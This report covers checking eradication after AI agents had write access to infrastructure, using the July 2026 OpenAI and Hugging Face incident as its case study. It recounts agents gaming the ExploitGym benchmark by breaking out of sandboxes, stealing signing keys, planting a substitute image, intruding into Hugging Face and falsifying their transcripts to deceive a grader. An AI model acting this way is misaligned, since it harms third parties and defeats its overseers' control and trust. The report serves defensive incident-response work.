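# Verifying eradication after an AI agent has held write access to infrastructure

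## What eradication means and what an agent can leave behind

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, which let it act on computer systems as well as produce text. Companies use agents to edit source code, configure servers, manage accounts and run tests. Most of this work requires write access, which is permission to change files, settings, code, accounts or data. Operators usually grant this access, but agents have also obtained it without authorization. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took administrator rights on an internal server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

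Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it made. An account it created or a script it edited may still give it, or someone else, a way into the system. In security, eradication means removing every such way in. Checking that the removal is complete is a separate job that depends on what the agent could reach and which tools the operator can still trust.

### Containment, eradication and recovery

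The vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised the current version of its guidance on handling break-ins, SP 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025. That document, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses "containment" to mean preventing an incident from expanding. Cutting a machine off from the network and revoking an agent's password are both examples of containment.

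Containment does not undo the intruder's changes to a machine, and it can trigger further damage. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012, since replaced by Revision 3) describes a malicious program that contacts another computer at regular intervals. If staff disconnect the machine, the contact fails and the program overwrites or encrypts the disk.

Nelson and colleagues write that the next stage, eradication, may require eliminating "persistence mechanisms and entry points". This includes deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts, and finding and fixing every weakness that the intruder used. In recovery, staff return systems to normal operation and confirm that they work, for example by restoring clean backups, rebuilding machines and changing passwords. The stages can overlap, since a team that rebuilds a server from scratch may eradicate and recover in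 one step.

Revision 3 changed the organisation of the guidance more than the definitions. The 2012 guide described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Containment and eradication now fall under Respond, while recovery has its own function. They explain that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and narrow, and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also dropped most of the detailed procedure because it changes too fast for a fixed document.

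Two differences between NIST's 2012 guidance and Revision 3 matter to an operator who wants proof that a system is clean. The 2012 guidance described eradication as eliminating "components of the incident", which is vaguer than the phrase about persistence and entry points. Revision 3 also adds a warning, missing from the older list of recovery actions, that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if it doesn't know the full tactics of a highly sophisticated intruder. Nelson and colleagues want staff to check restored systems for signs of compromise before putting them back to use, and to declare the end of recovery by criteria that each organisation sets for itself.

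### Persistence, re-entry and related terms

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, defines persistence as the techniques intruders use to keep access "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". One example is an extra administrator account with a forgettable name, which still works after the operator changes the password on the account the intruder stole.

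An intruder can re-enter a system without having left anything behind. Suppose a web server has a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on it, and the operator erases the server and reinstalls the same version of the software. Every trace of the intruder is gone, but the intruder can return through the same flaw. Persistence and re-entry look alike from outside because the intruder is back in both cases. However, the operator has to remove or replace something to end persistence, whereas preventing re-entry requires repairing a weakness. OpenAI had both problems in July 2026, when agents reached the internet through a different flaw two days after staff had rebuilt a server, and a different model later used secret key material that earlier agents had left in storage.

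A backdoor is a hidden way to gain access or trigger behaviour that the owner did not intend, such as a login page that accepts an extra password known only to the person who wrote it in. Intruders often use backdoors for persistence, including ones they did not create, such as a test login that a developer forgot to remove. A rootkit is software that hides itself by making the system report false information about its own state. For example, it can remove itself from the list of running programs that an administrator sees.

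The toolchain is the set of compilers, build servers and package tools that turn source code into running programs. A compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions. If a company's toolchain includes a server that builds its phone app, anyone who can alter that server can alter the app without changing its source code.

A copy or state is known-good if there is independent reason to believe the agent could not have altered it. A backup disk locked in a cupboard before the agent received its first login would qualify, but a backup on a network drive the agent could write to would not, even if it looked clean. The trusted base of a check is everything the check has to rely on without verifying. For example, a virus scanner reads files through the operating system, so the operating system is part of its trusted base. If the operating system returns a clean copy in place of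 an infected file, the scanner reports no problem.

### Where write access reaches

What an agent could have changed is a wider matter than what anyone saw it change. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, a guide by consultants at Deloitte, advise responders to ask what was reachable from the compromised session as well as what the attacker did. They include the other systems that trusted the model's output. Depending on its permissions, an agent's changes may sit in any of these places:

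- On running systems, an agent can start a program, schedule a task or change the settings that decide what starts with the machine.
- Firmware, the software built into a machine's components, can carry a change through a complete reinstallation of the operating system.
- An altered compiler can insert unwanted code into every program it builds, including programs whose source code is clean.
- Source code and packages carry a few changed lines to every machine that installs the next release.
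- Credentials let an agent return under a new account, or with a copied key that still works after its own login has gone.
- Data and backups can bring a harmful change back at the very moment when staff restore them.
- The agent's memory, meaning the notes and files that it consults in later sessions, can pass information or instructions to its next run.
- The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can change if the agent can write to the stored copies or if records of its work become training material.

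An agent can leave behind accounts, start-up settings and program files, all of which are familiar and covered at length in MITRE's catalogue. MITRE's catalogue for industrial control systems also lists firmware. The agent's memory is less familiar, and it can be stored away from the agent. OpenAI found that agents wrote notes into shared infrastructure as a form of external memory. OpenAI invited staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to examine the July incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), resetting an agent's workspace would have returned its own memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted on a shared board would have remained.

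These places depend on one another. A scanner relies on the operating system and on the toolchain that built the scanner, and the operating system relies on the firmware that started it. An operator who checks one layer therefore trusts other layers. That trust is often reasonable after an ordinary office break-in, because the intruder never reached the firmware or the compiler, but it is less reasonable when the agent's assigned job was to maintain the build server.

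### How an agent differs from a human intruder

Standard procedure starts by separating authorised activity from unauthorised activity. In *Eradication*, a page of Amazon Web Services' security guide for cloud customers, the investigator looks for unauthorised actions, unauthorised users and resources with unauthorised changes. This works fairly well against an outside intruder who had no permission to be there, but an agent may have had permission for everything it did. If it has maintained a company's deployment scripts for six months, its harmful change, if there is one, sits among hundreds of useful ones made under the same account name with similar comments. Deleting everything the account touched would remove the harm along with half a year of work. Restoring a copy from before the agent's first day would also lose that work, and the longer the agent has been in use, the older the nearest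 known-good copy is.

Agents also differ from ordinary intruders in intent. MITRE's description of persistence opens with an adversary trying to maintain a foothold, so investigators look where such an adversary would hide things. But an agent may leave a working key in a temporary folder simply because its task ended. OpenAI describes agents that wrote notes into shared systems to jog their own memory or to test how the system behaved. Other agents later found those notes and inferred that they could use the same place to collaborate, although nobody had planned a return. Persistence in a clean-up therefore has to mean anything that lets access survive, regardless of why the agent left it there.

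Agents can also generate more material than any small team can read closely. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Hugging Face's analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. On OpenAI's side, METR counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. METR's investigators gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used an estimated $400,000 of computing credit in six days on site. Many agents working in parallel also leave things behind in more places. OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated operation proceeds one step at a time or at the pace of one person's attention, since agents can share discoveries and build on each other's progress.

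An operator whose agent has misbehaved may run the same model again the next day, for instance because its software still needs testing. This has no real parallel in a human break-in. The new run has the same weights, much the same skills and quite possibly the same task. It may find what the earlier run left behind, or repeat the earlier run's route without finding anything. A test run without incident is weak reassurance because, as Meghnagi and colleagues point out, the same malicious input can succeed in one session and fail in the next. They suggest remedies such as tighter permissions, firmer instructions or a newer model, but add that each can alter the system's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so the operator must retest the whole system.

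The operator has some advantages that the victim of a human intruder lacks. There may be transcripts of the agent's actions and written reasoning; METR could read about 1,300 of these. The transcripts may not be reliable, though, particularly if the agent had write access to them. The operator can also often withdraw the model altogether.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

Finding a strange administrator account proves that something remained, but finding nothing could mean either that nothing is there or that the search missed it. This is true of every check on every layer.

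A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the search. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the agent left something behind, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it were there. Assume that the search raises no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that something remains is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If *p* is 0.5 before the search, a clean result from a search that catches nine in ten such things (*d* = 0.9) lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If the search catches only half of them, a clean result lowers it to 33 per cent. If the agent altered the tool that the investigator is using, *d* may be close to zero, and a clean result then leaves the probability at about 50 per cent. Nobody knows *d* exactly. A team can estimate it by planting harmless test items and counting how many the search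 finds, but the estimate holds only for things that resemble the test items.

Careful public statements claim no more than the investigation supports. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with the company's public models and datasets. The company later reported finding no database write from the nodes it had examined. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such statements "bounded findings" and notes that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that no write access existed. METR's staff likewise wrote that they could not rule out having missed cases in which agents falsified their own transcripts, since the more elaborate falsifications would by design be harder to detect. Such statements are reasonable to publish, and their value depends on how much the investigators examined. Nelson and colleagues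 warn that a superficial search for signs of persistence can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody thought to check.

The alternative to searching a system is replacing it. A team that wipes a disk and reinstalls the system from a known-good copy does not need to have found anything on the old disk. It does need to believe that the copy is good, that the installation tools have not been tampered with, and that the agent left nothing outside the disk. The team often bases that last belief on a search. In the procedure that AWS recommends, staff use logs and other analysis to list the affected resources, then delete or restore them. Anything the agent changed without leaving a record stays off the list and in service. Replacement also does not prevent re-entry if the known-good copy contains the flaw that the agent first used.

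## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: three clean-ups compared

OpenAI replaced a compromised server on 6 July 2026, and within 47 hours AI agents were using the new one to reach the internet. The company began a much larger clean-up on 19 July. In between, Hugging Face cleaned up its own systems after the same group of agents had entered them. It did not yet know whose agents they were. Both companies later published detailed accounts, which make it possible to compare what they removed, replaced and checked.

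The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still fetch software through Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI hosted itself. They shared a login for this server, and agents in earlier training runs had been using it since May to leave one another messages. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they guessed that it stored the answers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

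The main events, drawn from the two companies' accounts, were as follows.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights on OpenAI's package server |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI's responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt package server online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
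| 9 July | Agents start trying to replace a trusted image in the server's cache |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal settings from a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents steal the rebuilt server's signing key |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
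| 19 July | Agents running on a different model use the stolen key |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

### OpenAI's clean-up of 5 and 6 July

On 26 June, agents with a shared login to the package server used a flaw in it to gain administrator rights. They created new administrator accounts and then installed plug-ins, add-on programs that let them run commands on the server. Changing the shared login's password would not have removed the new accounts or the plug-ins.

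An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents' activity knocked the server offline late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the next day found the intrusion. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises the company more harshly, for failing to isolate the agents and for insufficient monitoring.

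The responders found an unauthorised lasting user account, unauthorised package repositories, the plug-ins and some changed settings. They took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They also stopped giving the shared login to new workloads, blocked the vulnerable part of the server and limited the kinds of request agents could send to it. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a set of notes on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that staff also deleted the agents' messages.

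Replacing the server was a better choice than cleaning it. OpenAI mentions one unauthorised account in describing what responders found, but its list of events includes two administrator accounts that agents created nine minutes apart on 26 June. If the responders missed one, it probably made no difference, because the account disappeared with the old server. Deleting only what they found would have left that account working.

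### Why agents were back on 8 July

On the server, the agents' return on 8 July was re-entry. OpenAI attributes it to a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and mentions no old user, plug-in or password that still worked on the rebuilt server. The new server ran the same product, so it had the same undiscovered weaknesses. It also answered some requests from users who had not logged in, so removing the shared login did not shut agents out. Willison notes that the agents used one of these openings to start a new message board, writing the messages into folder names.

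The responders had some evidence that their repair worked. At 12:56 on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. However, this result covered only the kinds of request used in those attempts. About 35 hours later, agents found a route the responders had not thought of.

The agents that found the new message channel after the rebuild ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of using the package server as a message board more obvious to the model. This is a learned habit rather than retained access, so calling it persistence would stretch the term. But it makes a new way in quicker to find, and no work on the server would have removed it.

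The agents also still had a reason to probe their surroundings, which they tended to do when they had an unsolvable task and a lot of time. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July with the same benchmark, ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved in many attempts, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Persistence elsewhere is harder to rule out. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents exchanged messages on a second Artifactory server on 17 June. OpenAI's description of the July clean-up covers one compromised deployment, and does not make clear whether that deployment included the second server or whether anyone examined that server.

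### The return on 19 July through a leftover key

Agents then took administrator rights on the rebuilt server too. On 13 July they used another unknown flaw to run code on it and stole its signing key. A signing key is a secret that a system uses to issue tokens that others accept as genuine, so anyone who holds it can issue a valid administrator token without knowing a password. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the theft for six days.

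On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test run found what the earlier agents had left: the encrypted key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for making tokens. All of it was in a part of the server's cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The agents decrypted the key and issued themselves a new administrator token, which the server accepted. OpenAI points out that they did not need an implant (a hidden program that keeps access open) because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted.

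This was persistence, since access survived because of something left behind. It is not evidence that the rebuild of 6 July failed, because the agents stole the key a week later. An ordinary search would miss this kind of leftover, as there was no strange program running or strange account to find until the agents used the key. Deleting their accounts would have achieved little, because they could have issued another token and created new ones.

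Deleting the key material from the cache would not have been enough either, because agents had also copied a signing key to an outside site, according to OpenAI's investigation. An operator cannot be sure of finding every copy of a stolen key, so the reliable fix is to make the server stop accepting it. OpenAI does not mention replacing this key in its report, but it does say that staff later removed Artifactory from the research environment, which left no server there to accept a forged token.

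The same day, other agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to break out of the package server's container and take full control of the machine underneath. Agents also read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored its passwords and keys, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Most of this activity took place in the more than five and a half hours between the first alert and the point when responders began stopping the test runs.

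### OpenAI's clean-up from 19 July

This time OpenAI stopped the tests before it tried to clean anything. Responders began ending the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI reports, they

- terminated six pods that the models had created (a pod is a group of programs that Kubernetes, software for managing clusters of machines, runs as a unit);
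- disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

These figures count only what responders found and dealt with, so the agents may have created more. OpenAI's list of events records that agent-created pods and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began to stop the runs, but does not identify who deleted them. If the agents did, some of the evidence was gone before anyone started counting.

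The counts matter less because OpenAI also replaced a great deal. Staff reimaged the worker machines they knew agents had compromised, overwriting the disks with a fresh copy of the system. They also began to rebuild the affected cluster from scratch, along with the Kubernetes service, the database and the storage systems. The reimaging covered only machines known to be compromised, whereas the rebuild did not depend on staff having found every change. OpenAI says it started the rebuild but gives no date for finishing it, and does not explain how it checked the new systems before putting them into use.

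The public record has a bigger gap on the 956 secrets. A rebuilt machine will still accept a stolen password if nobody has changed it. Willison records that OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, but the company's technical report does not give the number of the 956 that OpenAI replaced.

OpenAI did more to prevent re-entry than it had two weeks earlier. It initially cut off outbound network access for research workloads and required all of them to run inside small virtual machines. It also blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, because agents had created some on 19 July that could have exposed internal systems, and used its own models to search important infrastructure for further weaknesses. JFrog repaired the package server. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for one new version of Artifactory list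 eight flaws credited to OpenAI. This gives some idea of how many flaws a fresh install could contain.

OpenAI's report describes no later return, but this is weaker evidence of eradication than it may seem, because by 25 July the company had also shut down the research model that drove most of the activity. The agents most likely to find anything left behind were no longer running. Outside checking was also limited. OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but has not published their work. METR limited its independent review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which leaves out the reuse of the signing key and the clean-up that followed.

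### The replaced image in the cache

The investigation found one leftover that could have done damage even if no agent returned. Test systems often start from a container image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. OpenAI's package server kept copies of these images in a cache so that machines did not have to download them each time. Starting on 9 July, agents exploited a flaw in the cache to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from a benchmark called CyberGym.

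An agent had the task of breaking into one particular test machine, and it planned to run commands there by getting the machine to start up from the agent's image. But any machine that requested the trusted image by name might have received the substitute and run it automatically. An engineer could have triggered this by restarting a test machine, perhaps during the clean-up.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked and found no evidence that any other workload fetched or ran the image. How reliable that finding is depends on which records staff examined, and OpenAI does not say. The package server's download records would be poor evidence, because agents could run code on that server from 13 July. Records on the machines that might have started the image would be better, unless agents had reached those machines too.

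### Hugging Face's clean-up

Hugging Face faced a wider intrusion in a shorter time. Agents ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, by OpenAI's count, and gained administrator-level control of at least one cluster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes eleven machines running agent-controlled programs that restarted themselves when stopped. The agents also read many credentials at once. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) identifies one stored object that held 136 keys, two of which gave access to the company's private network and several of its clusters.

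Removing access piece by piece did not work while the agents were still active. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Their recorded activity ended on 13 July, after the security team cut their network access.

In its disclosure three days later, Hugging Face wrote that it had fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their foothold from the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution. It did not say how much it had rebuilt.

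The figure of about a third in most press reports comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which is close to a primary source. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, says in its press release that the post-mortem draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team. Rob T. Lee, a co-author, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the responders also reviewed the text. However, neither Lee nor Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which reprints a news article on the post-mortem, explains what the third is a third of, which could be machines, clusters or services.

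The rebuild was this large partly because the agents had scattered code from their hacking test across the network, and much of it looked like rootkits. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes the test code as harmless, but says the responders rebuilt a system whenever they could not tell test code from malicious code, and that they replaced every credential. The rebuild rule was sensible because proving that a suspicious file is harmless takes an expert's time and can go wrong, whereas replacing the machine removes the file either way. But roughly two thirds of the infrastructure stayed in service, and for that part Hugging Face was relying on its searches and logs.

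Rebuilding servers does not remove every form of access. The agents used a stolen key to enrol a computer outside Hugging Face in the company's private network. Delinea counts 181 such enrolments, although noze reads the same number as the devices the agent could reach. An enrolled device stays on the network's membership list after the servers are reinstalled, so someone has to remove it from that list. The agents had also stolen a signing key from Hugging Face, much as they had at OpenAI. Delinea reports that Hugging Face replaced the key, which made any tokens forged with the old one useless.

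Modest evidence suggests that the clean-up held. OpenAI did not begin shutting down ExploitGym until the evening of 19 July, six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face, and neither company reports a further entry in that time. It is unclear how many agents tried to get back in. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so for those two at least, the replacement had worked before OpenAI asked. OpenAI does not say how many credentials it found in total.

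### What "verified clean" meant

Hugging Face also stated in its 16 July disclosure that its software supply chain, meaning its container images and published packages, "was verified clean", but did not say how it had checked. It explained the check on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, the company found that its published images and packages matched their expected digests. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the digest.

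This is a strong check for a particular kind of tampering, and staff can use it without knowing what the agents did or being able to recognise malicious code. It would have exposed a substitution like the one in OpenAI's cache, where the image had the right name but the wrong contents.

The check still needs a trustworthy list of fingerprints to compare against. If the agents could edit the list, they could have added the fingerprint of an altered file. If they had changed a program before Hugging Face built it and recorded its fingerprint, the altered program would match the list. In their accounts, noze and Delinea do not explain where Hugging Face kept the list or when it recorded the entries. For packages the company published before 11 July, when agents first got into its systems, the result is convincing as long as they could not edit the list. For anything it built during the intrusion,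 the result is convincing only if they also left the source code and build machines unaltered.

### Could write, did write, released

Agents gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, the company's review confirmed this but found no unauthorised commits (saved changes), branches (separate lines of work) or changes to its automated build steps. OpenAI's later report, however, says that on 13 July agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change) and triggered the repository's automated build. The build then ran a small piece of code that sent a signal over the network. Somebody later closed the proposal and deleted the branch, and nothing from it reached a release or a live system.

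The two accounts may be compatible. A reviewer who examined the repository after the deletion would have found no strange branch in it. Hugging Face may also have been describing only changes that remained or took effect. Delinea, working from the same timeline, says more cautiously that write access "produced no change that shipped". Dubach observes more generally that the public account changed as the evidence did. But anyone who read only the phrase "no unauthorised commits" would reasonably have concluded that agents never changed the code, and OpenAI says they did.

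Such statements tend to conflate three claims: that agents could write to something, that they did write to it, and that the result ran or reached users.

| Place | Could agents write? | Did they write? | Did the change run or reach users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image in OpenAI's cache | Yes | Yes, they substituted their own image | OpenAI found no evidence that another workload fetched or ran it |
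| Private source repository at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | The build ran the agents' code, but there was no merge, release or deployment |
| Hugging Face's published images and packages | noze reports confirmed write access to the supply chain | No sign of it, as the files match their expected digests | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face's dataset-server database | Delinea confirms only read access | No writes from the compromised machines in the audit log | No sign of it |

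Each claim requires different work. Staff have to search or replace everything the agents could write to. To establish what the agents did write, staff need records, and deleting a branch can remove the most obvious one. It is often easiest to check whether a change was released, because the company can compare what it published with what it meant to publish.

A change can also matter without being released. Nobody merged the agents' change at Hugging Face, but a build ran their code on a build machine, and such machines often hold passwords or keep files for later builds. OpenAI describes the code as a network signal, which is harmless in itself, but Hugging Face would still have good reason to replace that machine and any credentials on it.

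Hugging Face's statement that it found no tampering with public models and datasets makes sense only if it refers to other people's existing files. The agents certainly wrote to the public platform, because they used public datasets there to pass commands and store stolen data. They also held working tokens for 14 Hugging Face users, all with write access.

The companies also differ over what agents did with Hugging Face's stolen signing key. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the forged tokens were seen reading only the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI had transcripts from the agents' side, while Hugging Face worked mainly from its own logs and those it recovered from a machine the agents had used. Most victims of an intrusion will never see the intruder's records,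 so when they report "no unauthorised commits", the finding covers only the state of the repository when someone checked it.

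## Reconstructing what the agent did from logs

To clean up completely, staff need a complete list of what the agent touched. They compile most of that list from logs, the records programs keep of what happened and when.

The list can be incomplete even when somebody has the missing information. OpenAI's on-call staff had known about the agents' message board since late June, but OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the messages during the clean-up of 5 and 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Leaders who did not know that the agents were cooperating had little reason to ask how else they might communicate once the first board was gone.

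Three groups later reconstructed the July events from different records. Hugging Face worked from the victim's side. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations, used records that OpenAI supplied. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by three people from the startup Parse and five collaborators, draws on links that agents had left on the public web.

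| | Victim's side | OpenAI's side | Public web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from a machine the agents used, matched with platform logs | Message-board entries and agent transcripts | Shortened web links |
| Amount recovered | About 17,600 actions | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts | Over 80,000 payloads |
| Time taken | Hours for the first log analysis | Six days on site, in three visits | About two weeks |
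| Known gap | Some encrypted payloads | Just under 10 per cent of activity on the board | Some material still undecoded |

A payload here is a script or piece of data that an agent sent somewhere to be run or stored. The totals for messages, actions and payloads are not comparable, since a single script could account for several of each.

### From actions to a list of changes

Hugging Face's best evidence came from outside its own systems. The agents had taken over a sandbox that someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. According to the passage Schneier quotes, investigators rebuilt the agents' actions from logs on that sandbox and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. Hugging Face's online replay of the incident lists 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July. The average was under three actions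 a minute. The Decoder reported two and a half days, which is closer to the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

Matching the two sets of logs mattered because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have changed files stored there. If a command in the sandbox log also appears as a request in Hugging Face's own records, an agent could have faked it only by falsifying both. The method is weaker for the requests that agents sent to Hugging Face through OpenAI's package server and public web services, because the sandbox would not have recorded them.

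A list of actions is much longer than a list of things to clean. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service in a trial mode, which only simulates the action. Investigators still have to read the failures, because a failed login with a stolen password shows that the agent had the password and may have used it successfully elsewhere.

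Staff also need to know when the agent acted, because a backup is safe to restore only if it is older than the agent's first change to that system. The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. An error that large could lead a team to restore a backup the agent had already changed.

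### Measuring what the records leave out

METR's work includes a rare public estimate of how much an investigation can miss. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. These contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, even though the selection method seems sensible. For the last visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for any transcript from the period that mentioned the message board, and found 1,196.

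The investigators discovered only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed it. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, METR would have published its findings without knowing about the falsification.

To test the larger collection, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found only the agent that was probably responsible, often because the transcript ended early or a restart had erased part of it. It found nothing for the remaining message. METR concludes that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

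This is in effect an estimate of *d*, the probability that a search finds something that is there. METR could make it without planting test items because two sets of records covered the same events. With a sample of only 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent. The estimate also applies only to agents that posted on this board. The sample could not have included an agent that worked alone or shared files only through an outside service.

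Swarm traces found records in shortened web links, which Hugging Face had missed. The researchers were looking into how OpenAI's agents had tried to use Parse's product in June when they came across a dozen of these links. Each held a fragment of a script and pointed to the next. The researchers then scanned millions of links from the same service and decoded the payloads. Agents had created almost a million of these links, which stayed public for more than two months after the attack.

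Hugging Face told the researchers that it knew agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list. It also said that the payloads duplicated ones it already had, and that it had cancelled the exposed keys in July. If that is right, Hugging Face learned little new about what the agents had done, but it did learn where they had left copies. Cancelling the keys had already made the copied keys useless, but Swarm traces reports that the links also exposed details of Hugging Face's internal infrastructure, which the company could not cancel.

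### Using AI to read the logs

All three groups had more material than people could read closely. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from distractions. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR had similar trouble inside OpenAI until OpenAI supplied a model without the cybersecurity filters. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

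Hugging Face says AI did in hours what would usually take days. Its disclosure does not give an error rate, which METR's experience suggests may matter. METR's AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, describing an agent's attempt to submit a change to Hugging Face's code, did not make clear that the change was malicious.

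METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR did not notice the model lying about the transcripts, but is not confident that it would have detected a lie. Hugging Face avoided using a model involved in the attack largely by luck, because it did not yet know which model had attacked it.

When an AI helps with a clean-up, its missed detections are much more serious than its false alarms. A new administrator account that it overlooks may survive, while a harmless file flagged by mistake takes someone an hour to check. It therefore makes sense to use AI to find leads, and ordinary database queries for anything that staff can list in full, such as every account created since the agent's first day.

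### False entries in the transcripts

Agents falsified results in at least 96 of METR's transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In one, a harmless test command appears with an output that it could not have produced. The agents wanted to deceive an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way. All the falsifications METR found were small tests that were easy to recognise once someone looked. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means.

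OpenAI's technical report appears to contradict this. It states that none of the observed tampering affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors "ultimately see".

OpenAI's logs may be faithful copies of what the logging system received, even though some of what it received was false. The agents falsified results at the moment the system recorded them, and METR found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry. Agents also edited some log files in their own workspaces, but METR's transcripts came from a different source and were not affected. The agents were wrong about the grader. METR understands that OpenAI did not use one that read transcripts, so false entries could not have misled it.

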